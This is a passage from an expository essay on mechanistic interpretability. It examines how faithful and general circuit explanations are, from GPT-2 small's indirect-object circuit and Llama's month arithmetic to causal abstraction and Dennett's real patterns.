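The behavioural test always used resampling, even when the faithfulness score used another type of ablation. This probably gives resampling an advantage, so the higher misranking rates for mean and zero ablation don't show that those methods are worse in general. The test can also barely detect when a circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes. The published circuit reproduced 99.00% of GPT-2 small's answers, but the model would make only about one mistake on 100 indirect-object prompts.

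Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals from outside a circuit with other values, and one circuit may perform better than another with those values even if it describes the intact model less accurately. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals, often a small one, whose restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal also held on new prompts.

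This shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. But every pair started in the wrong order, so any reversal counted as a repair, and the result doesn't establish that restoring signals makes rankings more reliable in general.

### Other forms of the sentence

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one form of a task works on another. They ran EAP-IG separately on seven versions of the indirect-object task and kept 5% of the connections in GPT-2 small each time, rather than using the published circuit. The versions differ in the order of the names, the number of people, whether they use the passive, whether they include an extra sentence, or whether they replace names with labels such as "Person X".

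They compared seven pairs of versions that differ in one respect. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the circuit found on the new version itself, by more than chance variation between prompts would explain. In six pairs, one circuit transferred and the other didn't. In the seventh, which compared names with letter labels, neither transferred:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on names | Faithfulness on letter labels |
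|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letter labels | 0.60 | 0.83 |

These two circuits shared 30% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for circuits from separate halves of the same data.

The six one-way results are weaker evidence that GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms. The circuit found on sentences where the repeated name comes first scored 0.89 on sentences with an extra clause, while the circuit found on those sentences scored only 0.56. On every other version, the first circuit either beat that version's own circuit or came within 0.06 of it. The search may have worked badly on some versions and missed connections that GPT-2 small uses for all of them. The result for names and letter labels is more convincing, because those circuits also failed on each other's prompts when Rai and colleagues used a slower method that ablates each connection directly.

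The study also shows that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. With the slower method, a circuit for completing repeated sequences of names scored −0.15 on indirect objects, and an indirect-object circuit scored 0.14 on the sequences. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.84 on indirect objects and 0.46 on the sequences, and nearly all of its connections also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A high average over mixed sentences therefore doesn't establish that the network handles them all the same way. This limit applies to the work of Wang and colleagues, who averaged over 15 templates and both name orders.

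### What the circuit was meant to explain

The best defence of the published circuit is that Wang and colleagues were asking a narrower question, which was how GPT-2 small performs the task on one distribution of sentences, where it rarely prefers the wrong name. An account of how the model usually finds "Mary" can be right about the main mechanism and still omit the influences that occasionally make it prefer "John".

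The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict another kind of mistake, which GPT-2 small makes when a text repeats both names. A mere summary of the model's right answers would have given them no reason to expect these mistakes.

This defence works for the claim that GPT-2 small tells the names apart mainly by detecting repetition, but less well for the claim that the 26 heads account for the model's behaviour on these sentences, because there are also gaps when the model answers correctly. Mistakes are too rare to explain all of the large differences between single prompts that Miller and colleagues found. When Zhang and colleagues tested the 63 additions under resampling, agreement on correct answers also rose, from 91.4% to 97.7%. Keeping any additional part of the network intact would produce some of that gain. But the search had chosen these additions under mean ablation, mainly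 for their ability to reproduce mistakes, so at least some of the missing heads probably also affect sentences that GPT-2 small gets right.

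## Exchanging the task and the training

The addition network and GPT-2 small differ both in their task and in how they learned it. A direct comparison therefore can't show which difference made one circuit easier to describe. Researchers have also studied the two missing combinations, a network that learned only indirect objects and a general language model that works out cyclic sums:

| Task | Trained on the task alone | Trained on general text |
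|---|---|---|
| Modular sums | One-layer transformer, modulo 113 | Llama-3.1-8B on months, weekdays and hours |
| Indirect objects | Transformers with one or two heads | GPT-2 small |

### Indirect objects without other text

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker where the model must give the answer. The correct answer is the name that appears only once, so after "John, Mary, John" it is "Mary". With six names there are only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them.

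The networks had no MLP layers or layer norms, and their vectors were eight numbers long. A network with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. When that head was split into two of half the size, the network had the same number of weights but got every input right.

The additive head attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The contrastive head attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and to the name that occurs only once, and it mainly raises the right name's score and lowers the wrong one's. As a simplified example, if the additive head adds 1 to both scores and the contrastive head adds 1 to the score for "Mary" and subtracts 1 from the score for "John", "Mary" ends up with 2 and "John" with 0.

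Two heads in one layer thus do a task for which GPT-2 small uses a chain of heads across many layers. Adhikari also trained a network with two layers of one head each, and those heads did form a chain. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93 points, and removing it from the keys lowered it by 27. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads likewise act on the queries of the name mover heads.

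The two-head circuit is small, but its description isn't exact. The contrastive head also raises the two names together somewhat, so its role overlaps with the additive head's. It is also unclear how the contrastive head finds the name that occurs only once. The model has a single layer, so no earlier part has compared the names, and each name's raw attention score depends only on that name and its position. The names can affect one another only because the attention weights must sum to 1. Adhikari shows where the head attends but doesn't derive this from the weights, and doesn't test the account by replacing the heads with idealized versions, as Nanda and colleagues did with their neurons.

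Adhikari reports no backup heads, but in the one-layer network only the output weights come after the heads, so nothing could have responded when a head was removed. The experiment shows that the task doesn't require redundancy. It is weaker evidence for Adhikari's suggestion that having to perform many tasks makes circuits in large models needlessly complicated, because these networks also differ from GPT-2 small in size, architecture and input.

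### Cyclic sums in Llama

The ideal counterpart would be GPT-2 small doing modular sums, but GPT-2 can't do them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested language models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2's accuracy was trivial, even though its internal representations of the weekdays form a circle. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, did much better and also had such circles. Engels and colleagues took this as evidence that the larger models compute with the circles, which would then work something like clocks, with seven marks for weekdays or twelve for months.

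*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different method in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February only in later layers. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

The best evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. Feucht and colleagues found a small set of directions that carry the result in layer 18, then copied the activity along them from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases, the model output the sum before wrapping around at 12, or that sum plus 100. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March but produced different numbers. A circular representation with twelve positions could not have distinguished 3 from 15. Copying from addition to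 months, weekdays or hours produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

Llama-3.1-8B got every month question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum had to wrap round. This also suggests that the model doesn't add months on a circle, where passing December would be no harder than passing June. Even for some questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activity revealed the correct sum, 30, in 63% of interventions.

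Sines and cosines are still involved, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained simple linear readouts on ordinary addition and found waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The evidence for the two longest periods is less clear, because neighbouring periods also fit well. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every wave, which would explain the stray hundreds in the copying experiment.

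To test whether these waves affect the answer, the researchers changed them to represent a different sum. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so changing it to 6 should produce June. This worked on average for every task, but they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, and the change largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The waves clearly influence the answer, but later layers may also use other information.

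In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of that layer's contribution to the addition. They fall into groups that each share one period, and the outputs of a group add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum modulo that period. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two readings of their input, unlike the ReLU neurons in the addition network. In 17 of the 28, one reading depends mainly on the hour in the question and the other on the number of hours to add. Llama can therefore combine the two inputs directly, whereas the ReLU networks need many neurons to approximate a product.

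Feucht and colleagues set either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The accuracies for the cyclic tasks cover steps of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in the layer | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
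| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Within their layer, the 28 neurons are nearly enough for the model to add, but the model still does far better than chance without them, so other parts must also carry information about the sum. When only the 28 remain in that layer, most of the new addition errors involve two large numbers, so the researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

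Feucht and colleagues also didn't work out how later layers turn 14 into February, the only step that makes the task modular and the one where the model fails most often. They couldn't determine how the model numbers the weekdays either. The copying experiments worked best when Monday was counted as 5, but the experiments that changed the waves worked best when Saturday was counted as 0.

At the position where the model gives its answer, the circle of weekdays appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, also found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuum. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's later activity changed in steps.

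An arithmetic task doesn't by itself guarantee a clean circuit or even the expected algorithm. The addition network was trained only on sums modulo 113, and its waves fit that modulus. Llama was trained on text, which contains a lot of ordinary decimal arithmetic, and it seems to reuse what it learned from that. It does poorly when prompted directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

### Parts that serve several tasks

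Parts of the indirect-object circuit are also reused in another task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, then compared it with the circuit for answering questions such as what colour a pencil is, given a list of three coloured objects. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. Three inhibition heads and a negative head belong only to the indirect-object circuit, and three heads that gather information about the question belong only to the colour circuit. The 78% figure depends on a cutoff, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure overlap.

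A head shared between tasks can seem purposeless, or even mildly harmful, to a researcher who studies only one of them. The inhibition heads, which steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, are also active on the colour task, although its circuit leaves them out. On that task they attend to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's performance.

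The study tested this interpretation by making three inhibition heads and one negative head attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This shows that the link between inhibition and copying also works in a very different kind of sentence. The experimenters had to know the right answer to make the change, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-2 medium could correct itself.

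The study found essentially no overlap, however, between GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and its circuit for picking a year later than a given year. Shared parts also aren't necessarily hard to describe. Llama's 28 neurons serve four tasks, and their activity follows much the same regular pattern in all of them. The difficulty may depend on whether the tasks need the same operation, as adding hours and adding months do, or only similar ones.

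### Retraining GPT-2 small

Two studies changed GPT-2 small's training but kept its size and the English sentences the same, which allows a closer comparison than swapping one network for another. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, researchers continued training the model on 6,360 indirect-object sentences alone. After 100 passes, the mean logit difference had risen to 26.83. The circuits they found in the retrained models had a faithfulness of 98% to 99.9%, compared with 87% for the original circuit in the original model.

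The circuit became more redundant as its faithfulness increased. It gained heads, its negative name mover heads became stronger, and backup head 10.10 began to act as a name mover head even when no heads had been removed. Self-repair after the removal of name mover head 9.9 also grew for much of the training.

This was a poor test of whether weight decay would eventually remove the circuit's spare heads. With the study's settings, standard weight decay would shrink an unused weight by about one part in a million at each update, or roughly 6% over the 63,600 updates in training. That is hardly enough to remove spare heads, whatever the task.

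Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead trains models to need fewer connections. Each round removes the connections that seem least important, then adjusts the model so that the remaining connections reproduce its original outputs. The method keeps a cut only if accuracy on the task and prediction of other text stay within set limits.

This method produced a circuit with 24 heads for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. A search that did not change the weights needed 61 heads to reach the same accuracy. The smaller circuit includes 17 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. It keeps all three name mover heads but omits three of the eight backup name mover heads.

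The smaller, condensed circuit also follows the proposed algorithm more closely. Senthil Kumar replaced the information that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry with the information from a sentence with the opposite answer. This switched the answer in 93.0% of pairs for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for the matched circuit from the unaltered weights, and 64.5% for the unmodified model.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that a general model's circuits must be large because it performs many tasks. The adjusted model kept most of its general ability, although a measure of error on unseen text rose by a median of 9% across all the models tested. Circuits may instead be large because ordinary training does little to concentrate a behaviour in a few parts of a model. But the method explicitly rewarded a small circuit, so its success doesn't show that training on one task alone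 would have the same effect.

### The differences that remain

Size is the hardest difference to control for. A two-head network can't contain eight backup heads, so controlling for size would require training a network with many spare parts on a single task. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, did this by training two-layer networks to sort numbers, a task that needs only one attention layer with one head. Removing the second attention layer either left accuracy at 100% or reduced it to about zero, depending on the random starting weights.

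For the same sorting task, a network's size affected which parts it needed. All the networks with vectors of length 32 that learned to sort needed both attention layers, but none of those with vectors of length 80 did. With two or three heads per layer, every head was necessary in any layer the network used. Removable heads became more common with four or eight. Spare capacity can therefore produce dispensable parts without training on general text. Gatmiry and colleagues didn't test whether the removable heads take over for others, so these heads may be idle rather than backups.

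Comparing models of different sizes also requires caution, because similar heads can have different effects even when both models learned from general text and do the same task. The negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's score, which helps the model, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 small mostly lower the right answer's score.

Adhikari's inputs also differ in that they are symbolic and contain no objects. The object in a sentence sometimes causes GPT-2 small to choose the wrong name, but any network trained on Adhikari's inputs would be free of that influence, however many heads it had. Adhikari also notes that it is unknown how complicated the sentences must become before two heads no longer suffice.

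Weight decay may matter too, since it plausibly removed much of the memorized material from the addition network. Adhikari used weight decay, but only at one strength, and the two-head network had few parts to remove. Training larger networks on the same names with several strengths of weight decay would show whether it also removes duplicate heads.

Training on a single task doesn't guarantee exact answers. Gatmiry and colleagues found that networks using only the first attention layer sorted random lists perfectly but failed on shuffled runs of consecutive numbers, which training almost never included. Addition modulo 113 has no such special cases, because the same formula covers every sum. No comparable formula determines the next word in an English sentence. After "John gave a bone to", the next word might be "Mary", "the" or "his", and GPT-2 small was trained to predict how likely each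 one is, not to follow a rule about repeated names.

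## Exact abstraction, idealization and real patterns

The three-step rule predicts GPT-2 small's choice of name in 99.3% of sentences, and five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the addition network's logits. Both descriptions are good but imperfect, and philosophers and computer scientists have developed several ways to say what such descriptions get right. Causal abstraction compares how the description and the system respond to interventions. Researchers who study idealization ask why a description leaves things out, and Daniel Dennett's account of real patterns concerns how much a description shortens the record of what happened.

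### Agreement under interventions

Causal abstraction treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network the variables are activations, and in an algorithm they are inputs, intermediate results and outputs. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Activation patching is one such intervention.

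Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. The definition uses two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The abstraction is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

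τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

An experimenter can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two procedures commute if they always give the same result.

This test is stricter than matching outputs, which only covers runs with no intervention. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out, it still doesn't settle where the network keeps each of the algorithm's variables. A stronger version, constructive abstraction, gives each of these variables its own non-overlapping group of network variables and ignores the rest of the network's variables.

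For GPT-2 small, one candidate variable is the repeated name that the model should avoid, and its proposed location is the output of the S-inhibition heads. If the location is right, replacing that output with its value from a sentence with the opposite answer should switch the model's answer. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar made this replacement in the unmodified model, and the answer switched in 64.5% of pairs. Millière and Buckner describe the usual score for such tests, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that have the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. A score of 100% means the algorithm is an exact abstraction, and a lower score means it is an approximate one. A rule that predicts 99.3% of GPT-2 small's ordinary choices therefore scores only about 65% on this test. Some of the information about the repeated name probably reaches the output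 by other routes.

Nanda and colleagues tested the addition network by removing activity or replacing it with formulas. Swapping activity between sums would test the commuting condition more directly. If a researcher replaced the activity for one frequency with activity from a different sum, the algorithm would predict a new score for each of the 113 possible results, which the researcher could compare with the network's logits.

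### Average and worst-case error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally approximate. The ideal gas law, for instance, is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for predicting and controlling them. They measure error by the distance between the results of the two routes, and let the researcher choose the measure of distance. In their basic definition, an abstraction's error is the largest distance that any allowed intervention produces under any background conditions. An error of zero means that the abstraction is exact.

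Suppose an algorithm has two variables, a total and an answer, and the answer always equals the total. In the network, the total is the sum of two neurons, p and q. The output neuron should add them, but it ignores any part of p above 3. With whole numbers, there are five ways to set the total to 4:

| p | q | Network's output | Algorithm's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
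| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The worst-case error for this intervention is 1. The average error is 0.2 if all five settings are equally likely, and 0.001 if p reaches 4 only once in a thousand cases.

Beckers and colleagues see good reasons to use averages. Someone could in principle bring a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater works that way, so a theory of room temperature can ignore the possibility. They therefore offer a version of the error that weights each way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. This version still takes the worst result among the algorithm's own interventions, so small errors for other totals don't offset a large error for one.

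Interchange intervention accuracy averages over all the swaps, so it can hide large errors on a few of them. In GPT-2 small, random removals of heads left only small gaps between circuit and model, but a greedy search found very large ones. A researcher needs the average error to predict the model's behaviour on ordinary text, but needs the worst case to guarantee that something will never happen. The worst case is much harder to establish, even for the addition network, where a researcher can check all 12,769 inputs but not every value that an intervention could give to 512 neurons.

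Small low-level errors can also become large high-level errors. Beckers and colleagues show that even when a simplified model is close to the real system in low-level terms, an exact abstraction of the simplified model may be a poor abstraction of the real one. Suppose the only high-level variable is which name GPT-2 small prefers. An error of 0.2 in the logit difference doesn't change this variable in a sentence where "Mary" leads by 3.56, but can reverse it in a sentence where "Mary" leads by 0.1.

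### Which omissions are justified

A measure of error doesn't explain why a description leaves something out. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished three reasons scientists use models they know are inaccurate. Galilean idealization simplifies a problem to make it manageable, and scientists expect to restore the details as their methods improve. Minimalist idealization keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon. Its omissions can be permanent because the missing details make no real difference to what the model explains. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one serves all their purposes, as when weather forecasters run models that make different assumptions.

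Leaving the MLP layers out of the GPT-2 circuit could be a Galilean or a minimalist idealization, depending on the question. If the question is how information about the repeated "John" gets from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, a description that covers only attention heads arguably isolates the main causes, because only attention heads move information between positions.

Defending the omission of the MLP layers as minimalist, when explaining why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary", requires evidence that these layers make no real difference. But Wang and colleagues found that the model prefers the wrong name when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. For this question, then, the omission is a convenience, and the layers still need to be explained. Ignoring the final layer norm is more plainly Galilean, since Wang and colleagues did so partly because the corrections were complicated.

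In the addition network, leaving out the path that bypasses the MLP is a good minimalist idealization for explaining the network's answers but a poor one for explaining its confidence.

There are also several circuits for the indirect-object task. The 13-head circuit comes closest to GPT-2 small's average logit difference, the 26-head circuit holds up better when researchers remove heads, and the version with 63 additions reproduces far more of the model's mistakes. A researcher might keep all three for different purposes. But they conflict less than Weisberg's examples, because each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. They look more like stages of a Galilean idealization, in which researchers gradually restore what the first account left out.

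### Patterns with exceptions

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description has to include the exceptions. He illustrated this with images of black and white bars with different amounts of noise. If few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the wrong dots takes much less space than listing every dot. If half of the dots are wrong, the exceptions take as much space as the full list, and no pattern remains.

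GPT-2 small's choices between names provide a simple test. Suppose that someone has the sentences and wants to record which name the model prefers in each. If each of the two names is correct half the time and the recorder knows no rule, each choice costs one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A recorder who knows the rule "choose the name that isn't repeated" needs to note only the exceptions, which make up 0.7% of the sentences. With the most efficient code, the average cost per sentence is

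0.007 × log₂(1/0.007) + 0.993 × log₂(1/0.993) ≈ 0.050 + 0.010 = 0.06 bits

For 100,000 sentences, this comes to about 6,000 bits instead of 100,000. The rule also has to be stated once. If that takes 100 characters at eight bits each, it adds 800 bits, which the savings offset after about 850 sentences. By Dennett's standard, the pattern is clearly real, even with its exceptions.

Weaker patterns can also meet the standard. When an extra sentence mentions the indirect object again, GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time. The three-step rule gives no answer there because both names are repeated. The rule "name the person who isn't giving" still applies, but recording the exceptions takes about 0.78 bits per prompt, so the rule shortens the record by only about a fifth.

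These figures describe a pattern in behaviour, so any system that made the same choices, including a giant lookup table, would have the same figure of 0.06 bits. The published circuit summarizes the model's choices slightly less well than the rule does. At the agreement rates Zhang and colleagues measured, recording the choices would take about 0.07 bits per sentence with the rule and 0.09 with the circuit, and the circuit itself takes much longer to describe. The case for the circuit therefore has to rest on what happens inside the network.

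One can look for compression there too. A formula that explains a share V of a quantity's variance saves roughly ½ log₂(1/(1 − V)) bits for each value recorded to a fixed precision. For 433 neurons in the addition network, a formula explains more than 85% of the variance, which saves at least about 1.4 bits per activation. These neurons have 5.5 million activations over all 12,769 inputs, and each formula needs only a few coefficients.

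Even this isn't enough to establish a mechanism, because a network may contain regular activity that it never uses. Millière and Buckner give the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word. For the addition network, evidence that it uses the regular activity comes from the effects of replacing and removing that activity. Wang and colleagues also have strong evidence from interventions, but they describe most of the attention heads by averages. "Mary" receives 59% of the name mover heads' attention on average, but a researcher can't infer from this how much it receives in a particular sentence.

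### Translations that fit any network

The definition of causal abstraction leaves open which translations are acceptable, and a translation can change a great deal. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two programs that each take four bits. The first program compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two comparisons agree. The second program compares the first pair and then computes the final answer in a single step, without comparing the second pair separately. But the first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison, so the second program can be translated exactly into the first.

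Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the definition becomes trivial without limits on the translation. If the translation can rearrange a layer's activations in any reversible way, and interventions use only values the network can produce from real inputs, then any algorithm for the task is an exact abstraction of the network. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

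The proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations in every layer. A complicated enough translation can act as a lookup table that maps each pattern to the values the algorithm would compute, and then to activations that produce the required output. Such a translation does the computing itself and uses the network for little more than a label for each input.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched models with random, untrained weights in 100% of interventions. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less accurately. An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model implements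 the algorithm.

One reply is that such translations don't generalize. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the translation's training data. Sutter and colleagues accept that generalization should play a central part in these analyses, and Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best settled by looking at generalization and prediction. Another reply is to allow only linear translations, which treat each variable as a set of directions in the network's activity. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the success of linear translations roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, whereas the most flexible translation succeeded almost perfectly throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. Linear translations sometimes did better than the model itself,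 so they may also have learned part of the task.

Linear translations have since turned out to be unsafe as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) imagines a language model with an extra neuron that the rest of the model doesn't use. The neuron is −1 when a sentence's subject is a man and 1 when it is a woman. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and its value is −0.5 for a singular subject, which produces "is". A linear translation can define a variable along the diagonal between the neuron and the verb direction. Swapping this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 1 to both quantities. The verb direction rises to 0.5, and the model writes "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect on the verb in the model itself.

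The researchers found cases of this kind in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

These results are less of a problem for the two circuits than for methods that search for a translation automatically. Wang and colleagues patched whole attention heads, which the architecture already defines. Nanda and colleagues used sines and cosines, then checked that the output weights read the neurons along the ten proposed directions. The unused neuron in the invented example would fail that check because it has no outgoing weights. The results still show why the weights provide evidence that a high score under interventions can't.

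### Several explanations for one network

Even with strict limits, more than one explanation may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The search found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates per circuit. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

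Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on more logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, possibly because extra tasks leave the network less spare capacity. This suggests that a network with a single task need not have the most clearly defined algorithm.

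The paper considers several responses. A pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physics already does this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Dennett similarly holds that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that both patterns can be real. Those who want a single explanation can set stricter requirements, for example that it account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit isn't enough, because that didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

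It is unclear how far the result extends to the addition network. XOR has only four combinations of inputs and a single yes-or-no output, so a wrong explanation can easily fit. An explanation of the addition network has to fit 12,769 inputs with 113 logits each, as well as the structure of the weights. These requirements rule out far more candidates, but the dispute over the clock and the pizza shows that more than one can remain. GPT-2 small is too large for an exhaustive search. The paper notes that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

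### Philosophers on the addition network

Philosophers have mostly used the addition network in debates about whether language models understand anything. Millière and Buckner cite it against the view that such models are giant lookup tables. They grant that this view fits the early, memorizing phase of training, but argue that in later phases the transformer learns a general, rule-like algorithm. The example supports their claim about what transformers can learn, but it is weak evidence about what a language model has learned, since the network was trained only on addition.

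Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish between having a concept, keeping track of facts and grasping a principle that connects many facts. The addition network is their main example of grasping a principle. In their view, it meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it replaced a collection of separate sums with one compact circuit that relies on facts of geometry and works for new cases. They call this understanding "crystallized", since the circuit stops changing when training ends, and contrast it with the ability to work out a new principle on the spot.

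Their argument depends on the network having a general method, but not on the formula fitting exactly. A network whose logits follow the cosines only loosely can still apply one method to every sum, and it makes little difference to the argument whether that method is the clock or the pizza algorithm. Critics could more easily object to the word "understanding" than to the evidence.

Beckmann and Queloz also list the indirect-object circuit among the examples of similar circuits in real language models. It is a less convincing case of grasping a principle, because its main signal seems only to choose between two positions in the sentence. Their description of language models as a "motley mix" fits GPT-2 small better. They mean that mechanisms of varying quality run in parallel, so cruder ones can override a good circuit. In one of their examples, a model has a circuit that follows the logical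 form of an argument, but is less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises because other mechanisms respond to the content. GPT-2 small's mistake about the bone is similar, since information about the object interferes with the S-inhibition heads. In both cases, someone who knew only about the good circuit would wrongly predict a correct answer.
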